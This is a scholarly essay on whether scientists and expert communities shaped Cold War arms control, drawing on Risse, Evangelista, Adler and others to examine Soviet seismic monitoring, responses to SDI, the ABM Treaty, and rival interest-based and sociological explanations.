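In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, which reprints his 1994 article on the end of the Cold War, Risse argues that experts first need a channel into the political system and then need allies inside it who can form a winning coalition.

In the Soviet Union before about 1988, the hard part for experts was reaching the top leaders. The leaders chose whom they listened to, and an expert they ignored could not get around them by campaigning in the newspapers or winning over a parliament. But the leaders could also change policy without first persuading voters or legislators, so if an expert did convince them, the new policy could follow quickly.

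In the United States, an expert can approach a senator, a congressional aide, the State Department or a newspaper, and one of them will probably listen. The expert's opponents can do the same. Because Congress and the executive branch share power, a proposal needs support from many people with different goals, and a later Congress or president can undo it. Evangelista (1995) applied this reasoning to Soviet and Russian security policy in *The paradox of state strength*.

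Risse compared how the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States responded to "common security", the idea that neither side in the East–West conflict could be safe unless the other felt safe too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought it to the Palme Commission, an international group of mostly retired statesmen that reported in 1982. The Soviet member was Georgy Arbatov, who headed Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could "only be mutual". Risse estimated that the idea took less than four years to affect Soviet policy and about ten to affect West German policy. West Germany's parties and coalition governments are slow to agree, but their agreements tend to last, and by the mid-1980s even the conservative chancellor, Helmut Kohl, talked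 in similar terms. In the United States common security remained a minority position.

The two periods are not quite comparable. Risse starts counting in the mid-1970s for West Germany, when peace researchers and Social Democrats began promoting the idea, but in 1982 for the Soviet Union, by which time others had worked it out. Still, Gorbachev endorsed it only eleven months after taking office.

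Risse also writes that these contacts had almost no effect on Soviet policy before Gorbachev, which seems too strong. In August 1983, under Yuri Andropov, the Soviet government stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty against them. According to von Hippel, discussions with American scientists had helped persuade the government, and its draft treaty drew heavily on one by the physicists Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. If Adler is right about the ABM Treaty, such contacts had already influenced Soviet policy under Leonid Brezhnev.

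### Policy entrepreneurs

Checkel took the idea of the policy entrepreneur from the study of American domestic politics and applied it to Gorbachev's foreign policy. A policy entrepreneur has a proposal ready and waits for a chance to press it on someone with power. That chance, often called a policy window, may be a crisis, a failed policy or the arrival of a new leader. The hotline had followed this pattern.

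Gorbachev came to office with clear plans for reform at home but, as Risse notes, few firm convictions about foreign policy. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, recalled that he had opposed Brezhnev's foreign policy without having a coherent alternative. Checkel found that researchers at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations supplied part of an alternative. Working through advisers such as Alexander Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov, they persuaded Gorbachev to stop analysing world politics as a struggle between classes and to see countries as dependent on one another.

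These researchers mostly did not get their ideas from foreign colleagues. Risse saw little evidence that contacts abroad mattered to them, except perhaps for Yakovlev's years as ambassador to Canada. But Checkel found that on military security, physicists at the Academy of Sciences and analysts at Arbatov's institute had more influence, and both groups met Western specialists regularly. So diffusion in Adler's sense may explain what Gorbachev thought about weapons but not his whole view of the world.

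Haas also expected leaders to turn to experts when they were uncertain. Checkel adds that they will turn to the experts they have access to. An institute whose former colleagues advise the leader has a better chance of being consulted than one with equally good arguments but no such contacts.

### What the Soviet archives contain

Adler had only one pair of superpowers to study, so he could not compare it with another. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista instead made comparisons within one country. He followed Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev, and then Russian policy in Boris Yeltsin's first years. This let him compare one leader's decisions on different issues, and different leaders' decisions on the same issue. He designed the study to include periods with and without policy windows, and cases where Soviet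 policy did not become more moderate.

Evangelista interviewed Russian and Western participants and worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the party's Central Committee. Some of the party files show how the leadership controlled access. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash wrote to Moscow proposing a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy sent the Central Committee a proposal for a delegation, which came before the party's Secretariat in February. These papers are good evidence that scientists needed the party's approval to go, but they do not show whether anything the scientists brought back changed a leader's mind.

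According to Spencer's notes of their conversation in March 1994 (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), Evangelista said that the archives held less than one might hope. He later singled out one document as particularly valuable, a report that Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote in September 1972 for the Academy's governing body. The report reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash to justify continued support from the state. Millionshchikov was writing four months after the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty and had good reason to present Pugwash as useful. The report is evidence of what he wanted his superiors to believe, and of the fact that the group still had to argue for its existence. Evangelista wrote in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that newer research on Soviet scientists in Pugwash tells a much richer story than he had been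 able to.

Evangelista concluded that transnational groups "at times played a crucial role" by giving a closed society information and ideas that favoured moderate policies over hard-line ones. The evidence is better for the two cases from the 1980s than for the earlier ones, because many participants wrote about them and some Soviet documents have since become available.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

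The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. American weapons laboratories argued that the Soviet Union could pass off small tests as earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspections inside the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government refused to allow as many as the Americans asked for.

Seismologists later improved their ability to tell explosions from earthquakes by recording higher frequencies. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces two records that a Norwegian station made on the same day in 1979. The first, in the frequency range normally used for earthquakes, shows only a distant earthquake. The second, at higher frequencies, shows a sharp spike from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan. High-frequency waves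 fade with distance, so instruments near a test site could detect even smaller explosions, but somebody had to get permission to put them there.

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan declined. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that the Soviet government might let an outside group set up seismometers on its territory. Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had travelled to London with Gorbachev in December 1984 and had since become one of his close advisers.

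Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar plan. In early 1986 he wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev. The Soviet foreign ministry found the plan unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised him to try the Soviet Academy instead. At a meeting in Virginia in March, a Soviet delegation led by Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute, liked the plan.

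Von Hippel saw the difference between the two routes on a visit to Moscow in April. He went with a group of parliamentarians to see Shevardnadze, who replied politely to their statement. Von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything, so he suggested seeing Velikhov, whose first question was "Do you have any good ideas?" They agreed to hold a workshop the next month. Participants there discussed three Western plans, of which only the NRDC's did not need the American government's cooperation. Velikhov sought approval from his government over a weekend and then signed an agreement for stations around the main test sites in both countries.

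Velikhov urged the Americans to come in about a month. The project met strong opposition when the Politburo, the party's highest body, discussed it, according to *An appreciation* of Velikhov (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). But the American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and was soon recording within 200 kilometres of the test site. It seems to have helped that the scientists moved faster than their opponents and that Velikhov had access to Gorbachev.

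Most senior officials in Washington also disliked the project, but middle- and lower-ranking officials made many of the decisions. Evangelista, drawing on a study by Philip Schrag, describes how these officials applied their usual rules to each request. Export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, but Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas. The Soviet seismologists reached Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

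The paradox describes the American debate over a test ban well. Access to Congress took only weeks. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House, which voted to stop all American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The Reagan administration, Republicans and some leading Democrats, including Senator Sam Nunn, then defeated the measure. Supporters needed six more years to get a halt through the Senate, and George H. W. Bush signed it into law in October 1992. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but the United States has never ratified it.

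The Soviet case is less clear, because Gorbachev had stopped testing before anyone offered him seismometers. He already had the goal, and the scientists helped him make it credible. Still, letting foreigners monitor a test site from inside the country was a large change for a government that had resisted inspections for decades. Von Hippel thought the seismic stations had more political effect than the testing halt, because they showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil.

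Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms-control adviser, explained the new openness differently. He thought Soviet leaders had realized they would learn more from inspections than the Americans would. Evangelista replied that Soviet officers remained extremely wary of foreign inspectors. In 1987 Velikhov and the NRDC also took members of Congress to see a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. Nitze's explanation does not account for this concession, since the Soviet side asked for no visit in return. But Evangelista allowed that the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, which had nothing to do with American scientists, had probably increased Gorbachev's support for the seismic project.

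### Whether to copy Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, followed. It researched lasers and other weapons, many of them based in space, meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build a similar system.

By then Velikhov had succeeded Artsimovich as head of fusion research and Millionshchikov at the Academy. That spring he founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old debate with the roles reversed and have Soviet physicists explain to Americans why missile defence was a mistake. The committee sent American scientists an open letter asking whether they had changed their minds. Only the Federation of American Scientists answered directly,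 and its leaders flew to Moscow in November.

Velikhov knew without American help that such systems had weaknesses. Around 1980 he had taken part in a party review of a Soviet plan for interceptors in orbit, which the reviewers rejected as too costly and too easy to attack. American influence is clearer in how the committee worked. Its members took descriptions of the weapons from American magazines and did rough calculations in the style of Garwin and Hans Bethe. They concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat a defence in space for much less than the defence would cost. Soviet engineers could, for example, make missiles spin, so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, or shorten the time their engines burned, so that the defender had less time to hit them. When the committee published its analysis as a book in 1986, angry citizens demanded that the state prosecute the authors for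 revealing how the country would beat the American system.

Von Hippel thought the committee had almost no direct effect on the American debate. He thought it mattered more in Moscow, where it helped persuade Gorbachev to announce an "asymmetric response" of cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet Star Wars.

The papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee adviser on the defence industry, make it possible to check this against Soviet decisions. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses them to show that the scientists did not prevail at first. Velikhov also chaired an official commission on SDI, which concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The weapons ministries went ahead with their own proposals, bundling old projects with new ones to get more money. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power,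 the Central Committee and the government approved two large research and development programmes on ground-based and space-based defences. Podvig thinks the sceptical reports may even have helped the ministries by recommending further research on beam weapons.

The policy changed after Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days later the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The Defence Council received detailed plans in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. Most of the projects relied on proven technology and cost relatively little, and Podvig argues that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in missiles. The space weapons lost support. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser, but it failed to reach orbit. Officials had cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons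 tests before the launch, and work on the next version had stopped by September.

The committee's advice had therefore been available for about three years when the leadership adopted a plan of that kind. This fits Checkel's account of entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready until someone needs it. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that a convinced leader in a centralised state can act at once. But there is some evidence that Gorbachev was not yet convinced in 1985, since it was in March 1986 that he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

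Even then, Gorbachev could not simply give orders, because Soviet politics also involved coalitions, though among fewer people and in private. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, points out that reformers had only a slender majority in the Central Committee chosen in 1986, so Gorbachev had to build a coalition for each issue. He could act more freely only after he cleared out the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988.

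Historians also disagree about the influence of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev released from internal exile in December 1986. At a Moscow forum two months later, Sakharov argued that SDI would fail and that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limiting it. Von Hippel and colleagues believe this helped persuade the Politburo, although Velikhov and Sagdeev had already told Gorbachev the same thing. Westwick calls the story that Sakharov dispelled the fear of SDI "mythology". Gorbachev did drop the condition for medium-range missiles a few weeks after the forum, but the Soviet side kept it for long-range missiles until 1989, when Shevardnadze gave it up without the approval of the agency heads who usually settled such positions.

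### Prediction and hindsight

Risse wrote that in the Soviet Union the experts' impact depended almost entirely on the leadership's willingness to listen. A critic can object that this fits any outcome, because whether Gorbachev or Brezhnev was willing to listen is judged by whether he took the scientists' advice. Nobody in 1984 could have predicted from the structure of the Soviet state that the next leader would prefer Velikhov to the weapons ministries. Gorbachev may also have chosen advisers who told him what he wanted to hear, perhaps because he needed to spend less on weapons.

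Risse answers that Gorbachev had too few settled ideas about security for this to be a full explanation. The experts turned a general unease about foreign policy into specific proposals, and Gorbachev carried out some of them, to the disadvantage of his own armed forces. But Risse concedes that the same ideas also helped to justify decisions, and that nobody can separate the two effects.

Evangelista has a better answer because he studied a case in which the political structure changed while the country and many of the experts stayed the same. From about 1989, the Communist Party lost its monopoly of power and Soviet scientists could campaign freely, but he found that they had less effect on policy than before. Their opponents had gained the same freedom, and by 1990 military officers in the new parliament were publicly defending nuclear tests. The leadership could also no longer count on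 obedience. *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (2009), a chapter in a book edited by Risse, opens with a former Soviet foreign minister's remark that directives from above work only where shared interests or "bonds of obedience and fear" hold people together.

This makes the theory more testable than the critic allows. In a note to *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista accepted that a state that became more centralised should show the opposite pattern, provided that experts had similar windows of opportunity. That condition matters because new leaders create windows in open states too. Evangelista credited Cochran, von Hippel and the NRDC's Christopher Paine with much of Bill Clinton's turn against nuclear testing in 1993, when their Russian colleagues were losing influence.

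Evangelista's argument about centralised power is hard to test on the years after 1989, because the Soviet state was also running out of money and then broke up. Some experts also succeeded in those years. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted and sold 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium for roughly $17 billion. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, found that American and Russian experts had the most influence in the chaos just after the Soviet collapse and lost it later, as the Russian scientists ran short of resources. That finding fits Haas's argument about uncertainty better than Evangelista's, although Neff had the advantage of offering a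 bankrupt government something it could sell.

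## The view that interests and power decide, with or without experts

National interests can explain Neff's uranium deal with little reference to Neff. Russia had surplus uranium and no money, and the United States wanted fewer Russian warheads, so somebody would probably have proposed a sale eventually. Scholars who put interests and power first explain the ABM Treaty in much the same way. They think leaders know roughly what they want, or soon learn it from circumstances, and then pick the experts who suit them.

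In the American debate over missile defence, a president who wanted a defence and a senator who opposed it could both cite founders of the arms-control field. Johnson announced a missile defence against the advice of his science advisers. Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND studies of vulnerable bombers had supplied much of the arms controllers' theory, testified for Nixon's Safeguard system in 1969 because he thought it would protect missile silos. Donald Brennan, who had carried the arms controllers' arguments to Soviet scientists at Pugwash, published "The Case for Missile Defense" in *Foreign Affairs* the same year. In early 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his projects, Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had brought the scientists into the White House under Eisenhower.

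### Believers in a bargain

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, contributed a friendly critique, *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), to the same volume as Adler. He describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who want a particular policy adopted. To succeed, they need to grow into a winning coalition, with enough adherents to make the policy work. Their opponents need only a blocking coalition, large enough to stop it. Either kind can include states, domestic interests and groups that cross borders.

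The fight over Safeguard fits this view fairly well. The scientists were too few to block the system by themselves, but they came within one vote of doing so with the support of suburban residents and war-weary senators, most of whom could oppose the system without believing the scientists' theory.

Sebenius complained that the epistemic communities approach had practically no theory of bargaining, although bargaining is how a community ultimately gets the policies it wants. Scholars who ask only whether two states cooperated overlook who got the better terms. Suppose two possible treaties, A and B, would each leave both sides better off than a weak treaty, C. One government prefers A and the other prefers B. The first can commit itself to C unless its rival accepts A. Any treaty they sign will count as cooperation, but its terms will depend on which government could commit more convincingly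 and which would lose less by walking away.

Sebenius thought experts can change the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides see as better than no deal, by changing what the parties believe they would gain. He also admitted that negotiation analysts take preferences as given and cannot say where they come from, which is what Adler wanted to explain.

John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement shows how expert influence and state power might fit together. During the Second World War, British and American officials could not agree on trade, because Washington wanted to end the preferences that Britain gave its empire. Economists led by Britain's John Maynard Keynes and America's Harry Dexter White made more progress on exchange rates and international lending, where fewer voters and industries had a stake. But their agreement did not settle how much countries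 with surpluses would have to lend to countries with deficits. Keynes wanted large automatic credits. The United States would have had to supply most of the money, and the final terms, agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, were much closer to White's plan.

Haas treated this as a limiting case for his theory, because the experts influenced the form of the policy but not how much the richer state would pay for it.

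### Deterrence as the teacher

The political scientist Steve Weber offered an explanation in which leaders could learn without experts to teach them. His *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) starts from realism, the theory that states' behaviour depends mainly on the distribution of power in a world with no government above them. Weber agreed with realists that the invention of the bomb did not by itself change that world, but he thought it changed in the 1960s, when both superpowers deployed large nuclear forces and the means to deliver them. Each could then destroy the other, whatever its rival did. Weber thought this gave them a new role as joint custodians of the international system, and that this role led to the détente of the 1970s.

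A Soviet marshal could notice American submarines without reading Schelling. The condition was visible to anyone, and leaders who ignored it would eventually have been badly frightened. But Weber did not think fright was the main cause of détente. The Cuban crisis led to a thaw and probably to the test ban of 1963, whereas the much wider détente of the early 1970s followed a period of relative calm.

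Soviet leaders described the United States as the side that had learned. From 1967 to the mid-1970s, Brezhnev and others repeatedly said in major speeches that growing Soviet military strength had made American foreign policy more realistic. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, later wrote that in 1963 the United States could still have disarmed the Soviet Union in a first strike. He regarded escaping that inferiority as a critical achievement.

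If Ogarkov's view was common in Moscow, it accounts for the delay that Adler has trouble explaining. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in American superiority, so Soviet leaders had good reason to reject it even if they fully understood the argument about defences. By the early 1970s a limit would protect their new equality, so they could have changed their policy without changing their beliefs about how nuclear wars begin.

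Weber recognised a difficulty in his account. If both sides learned from deterrence, they should have learned the same lesson, but they did not. At the 1972 summit the superpowers signed both the ABM Treaty and a declaration, the Basic Principles of relations between them. Soviet leaders called the declaration the most important achievement of détente and seldom spoke of the treaty in those terms, while most American leaders thought the declaration minor and the treaty central. Just before the signing, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, said the talks implied a Soviet commitment to stop building the large missiles that worried Washington. The Soviet Union went on to deploy new and more accurate ones. Weber concluded that the two governments had not always adjusted to deterrence in parallel ways, and that this limited détente and helped to end it.

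This is also a problem for Adler. The superpowers may have shared an understanding about missile defence, but it was much narrower than the Americans thought.

### The costs that drove Gorbachev

The case against expert influence on the end of the Cold War is economic. In the mid-1980s the CIA estimated Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 percent of national output, more than twice the American share. Western and Japanese companies were spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet economy was largely shut out. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) used newly released sources to argue that these changes in global production influenced Soviet foreign policy much more than scholars had thought. They do not deny that Gorbachev had new ideas, but they argue that material pressure produced the demand for such ideas, so the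 ideas do not independently explain the Soviet retreat.

This view directly challenges the claim that Soviet physicists and institute researchers changed Gorbachev's mind. It holds that Gorbachev listened to Velikhov because a country in decline needed Velikhov's cheap countermeasures, and that without Velikhov he would have found someone similar.

Robert English, who wrote a history of Gorbachev's advisers, replied to Brooks and Wohlforth that the advisers had developed their ideas decades before the economic crisis and that many powerful people in Moscow still opposed retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth had claimed only that political leaders agreed on the need to shrink the armed forces and reduce the costs of empire. Scholars still dispute whether the generals agreed.

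The cost argument explains why Gorbachev might refuse to copy Star Wars. It does much less to explain why he let American scientists set up seismometers near a Soviet test site, since that saved hardly any money and his foreign ministry had opposed it. A leader short of money can retreat without giving foreigners access.

### What historians found in Washington

Adler wrote before most of the Nixon administration's records were open. Historians have since used them to study what the president and his advisers said to each other about the treaty, and their findings mostly support the interest-based view.

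James Cameron studied declassified conversations between Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon and their closest advisers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Double Game* (2018), which introduces his book of that name, all three presidents struggled to reconcile their own convictions about the arms race with what the public demanded. Kennedy and Johnson promised nuclear superiority in public but privately doubted that it was worth much. Nixon still believed that superiority mattered, but Congress would not pay for it. In Cameron's account, Nixon therefore publicly accepted a condition of mutual vulnerability that he disliked, and signed the arms controllers' treaty without believing their theory.

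John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), used declassified records of the Nixon administration to show that some officials wanted an agreement to help the United States compete with the Soviet Union, which was adding missiles faster. On the day they signed the ABM Treaty, the superpowers signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry, an area where the United States was ahead. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, supported the agreements on condition that Congress paid for a new submarine and a new bomber.

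Brendan Green reached a similar conclusion in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), also mainly from American government records. He argued that American leaders doubted that mutual deterrence was as secure as the theory implied. They expected to do badly in a race to build more weapons, because Congress and the voters would tire of it. They preferred to move the competition towards quality and technology, and arms control was a way to do that.

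The negotiations over the number of defended sites show how little the theory guided the White House. In the spring of 1970 the American delegation proposed that each country defend only its capital, which would have let the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, expected a refusal. But the Soviets had concluded that a race in defences was not in their interest and wanted tight limits. A government that believed missile defences were dangerous would have welcomed that answer, but Nixon and Kissinger spent the next year or so backing away from their own proposal and asking for more sites.

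Congress set stricter limits than the treaty did. The treaty allowed one site near Washington and another beside a missile base. In 1974 Congress refused to fund the Washington site, and the two countries agreed to keep one site each. Congress then voted to shut down Safeguard's only site, in North Dakota, almost as soon as the army had declared it ready. The system went out of service in February 1976.

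All this counts against a simple version of Adler's story, in which experts persuade a president and he makes a treaty. It counts less against a version in which experts persuade enough other people that the president doesn't have to believe the theory himself. Senators constrained Nixon, and the scientists' testimony had helped them do so. McNamara, whom the scientists did persuade, had raised the idea with Moscow before Nixon took office. Smith, who led the talks and directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also took the theory seriously.

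### What is known about Moscow

The Soviet evidence is thinner. The best-known inside account of Soviet decisions is *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev, a researcher who later advised Soviet negotiators, and Nikolai Detinov, a general who had helped to prepare Soviet positions for the talks. It relies largely on what participants knew and remembered, so it cannot show what leaders said in a particular meeting. *The Big Five* gives practical reasons why the Soviets changed their minds about missile defence: it cost too much, the Soviet version did not work well enough, and the Americans might build a better one.

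Other evidence fits this. In 1963 Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer whom Khrushchev favoured, proposed a missile defence of the whole country. Khrushchev's successors dropped the plan soon after they removed him from power in October 1964. The smaller system around Moscow could stop only a handful of single-warhead missiles, and in 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with three warheads that could each be aimed at a different target. That year the Soviet Union stopped work at sixty-four launchers, well short of the number American intelligence thought it had planned. Soviet leaders had a weak defence and a rival who might build a strong one, which gave them good reason to want a treaty even without a theory of stability.

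Soviet scientists may still have told the leaders that the Moscow system was weak. The Politburo commission that supervised the talks included Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences and a mathematician who had worked on Soviet missiles and spacecraft for years. He had access to the leaders that most Pugwash scientists lacked, and the training to judge the system for himself. His presence is therefore evidence that experts mattered, but not that American ideas did.

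Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, later studied *Military Thought*, a journal that the Soviet General Staff restricted to its own officers. In a 1969 article there, General V. I. Zemskov warned that the nuclear balance could break down if one side built a highly effective missile defence while the other lagged far behind. This is close to the arms controllers' argument, and Zemskov was not writing for Americans. But he described a danger to the side that lags, and Soviet officers then had reason to think that side would be their own. He could have taken the point from American books or worked it out from the state of Soviet radar.

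### A game of restraint

Simple arithmetic helps show what experts would have had to change. Suppose each government must choose between building a missile defence and holding back, without knowing what its rival will do. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome looks to the government choosing.

| This government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
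| Race | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome, and holding back while the rival races is the worst. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint scores 4 if the rival holds back and 0 if it races, so its average score is 4*p*. Racing scores 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it races, so its average score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds. At even odds, restraint averages 2 and racing averages 2.5, so a government will race even if it would much prefer joint restraint.

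If the 3 is raised to 5, a government gains most by building a defence while its rival has none. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would choose to race, because it would get 5 from racing and 4 from restraint.

Experts can therefore matter by changing either what a government believes about its rival or how it sees its own payoffs. An American physicist who returned from Moscow with good evidence that Soviet leaders also feared a race in defences would raise *p*. That might be enough to change the government's choice in the first game, but it would make no difference in the second. There, experts would have to change how the government sees its own payoffs, for instance by convincing it that the rival could defeat the defence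 cheaply, so that the 5 is really a 3. The scientists made this kind of argument to McNamara about decoys and warheads.

Monitoring also changes the payoffs. If satellites reveal a Soviet building programme early enough for the United States to respond, holding back while the rival races might be worth 1 instead of 0. In the first game, a government would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival even slightly more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

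A defender of the interest-based view can accept all of this and still say that experts were unnecessary. Failed tests and large bills also lower the payoff for building a defence alone from 5 to 3. If the game repeats, two governments may cooperate even when that payoff stays at 5. Suppose each expects that if it ever builds a defence, the other will race from then on. A government that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while restraint would have given it 4 each time. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, restraint is worth 4/(1 − *d*) and cheating 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is better whenever *d* is greater than one-third. Governments that care moderately about the future can therefore cooperate without experts, though each must still expect the other to see the game in the same way.

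### Adler's reply

Adler's approach in *The emergence of cooperation* conflicts with structural realism, but he accepted that both superpowers had an interest in avoiding nuclear war. He argued that this interest did not determine the form their cooperation took. They could have cut offensive missiles and kept the defences, which most people would find more natural than promising to leave their own cities exposed. Gromyko proposed something along these lines in 1962, Kosygin told McNamara in 1967 that offensive weapons were the problem, and by 1969 Brennan was making a similar case to Americans.

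Some of Sebenius's evidence supports Adler here. Sebenius describes a bargaining exercise in which experienced negotiators from many countries received confidential instructions that fixed what each side valued. Their agreements ranged widely across the possible deals, so knowing both sides' interests was not enough to predict what they would sign. Adler and Haas could have made more of this. Sebenius notes that they mentioned the possibility of several stable outcomes almost as an afterthought.

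The critics' best answer is that technology had limited the options. An extra warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it, so limiting defences may have been the only bargain likely to last. That seems right about the physics, but the physics was the same in 1964 and 1967, when Soviet leaders rejected this bargain. Either somebody had to explain the reasoning to them or, as Weber's account suggests, they were waiting until their missile force had caught up.

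### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Timing could help show whether experts changed minds in Moscow. If they did, Soviet officials should have begun to repeat the experts' argument before cost, failure or parity gave them another reason to accept it. There are signs of disagreement in Moscow in February 1967, four months before Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro. *The New York Times* reported hints of a Soviet shift on missile defence, *The Washington Post* reported a denial the next day, and within a week the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, had commented in *Pravda*. The Soviet Union was then still well behind in missiles, which slightly supports Adler's account, but its engineers were already having trouble with the Moscow system. The timing of the new American missiles is also inconclusive. The United States first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads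 in August 1968, two months after Gromyko agreed to talks, but American officials had disclosed the programme the year before.

The alternatives that leaders rejected are more revealing. A complete ban on missile defences would have served the arms controllers' theory best. The Soviet side showed interest in one during the talks, and Smith wanted to pursue it, but Nixon did not. By 1971, Soviet negotiators were closer to that theory than the American president was. But a complete ban also suited the Soviet Union because it had the worse technology. A better test would be a case where Soviet leaders gave up a cheap, effective defence because they feared how Washington would respond, but they had no such defence in 1972.

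That leaves officials' private reasoning, which is the hardest evidence to get and the most valuable. Nixon's conversations are good evidence because he had little reason to perform for Kissinger. The Soviet equivalent would be papers from the Politburo commission, or from the ministries that advised it before June 1968. The critics expect those papers to be about cost and weakness, and if they cover only radars, budgets and the American lead, Adler's account of diffusion is in serious doubt. But if officials wrote in some of them that a Soviet defence would drive the Americans to build more missiles, somebody in Moscow had accepted the causal theory, and a historian could try to trace where it came from. Wohlforth, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, warned that new evidence never settles such debates by itself, though he thought it could do more where scholars had stated their disagreement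 sharply, as they have here.

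## The view that expert agreement is itself political and can be wrong

A Soviet memorandum repeating the American case against missile defence would show that the argument had reached Moscow, but not whether it was true, or why Soviet officials had listened to arms controllers rather than to Americans who expected to fight and win a nuclear war. Sociologists of knowledge, who study how societies decide what to believe, think power plays a large part in which experts are heard and which claims are accepted as true. Governments and other institutions help decide who counts as an expert, and those experts then help decide what counts as knowledge.

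Adler conceded much of this in *The emergence of cooperation*. He accepted that nuclear strategy was an "imaginary" science whose theories nobody could test, that the arms controllers had expert rivals, and that the spread of their ideas to Moscow was somewhat hegemonic. These admissions are more damaging together than separately, because if no evidence could decide between two camps of experts, something else must have, and a superpower then passed on the winners' view to its rival. In a later interview with Faculti (2023), Adler went further and said that work on epistemic communities had neglected the relationship between knowledge, power and practice.

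### Who counts as an expert

In Future Earth's *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and technology, described this process as the co-production "of science and social order, of is and ought". She means that people work out what the world is like and how to run it at the same time, and that each affects the other. Hughes (2024), in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, highlights Jasanoff's view that institutions already have preferred kinds of expertise and ways of settling disputes when a new problem appears.

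Governments can influence whose knowledge counts as expertise. RAND's analysts studied the vulnerability of bombers for the Air Force, which owned them. A bishop or a survivor of Hiroshima could also claim to know something about nuclear war, but the Pentagon had no use for that kind of knowledge. The scientists who advised Eisenhower owed part of their authority to the fact that he had appointed them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that the American government initially selected the community Adler studied.

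RAND was still right that bombers parked in the open were easy to destroy, and anyone with the right figures could have checked. The critique is stronger against the next step in the argument, from the vulnerability of weapons to the claim that a country is safer if it leaves its own cities undefended. That step depends on how frightened leaders behave, and the analysts' figures were little help in predicting that.

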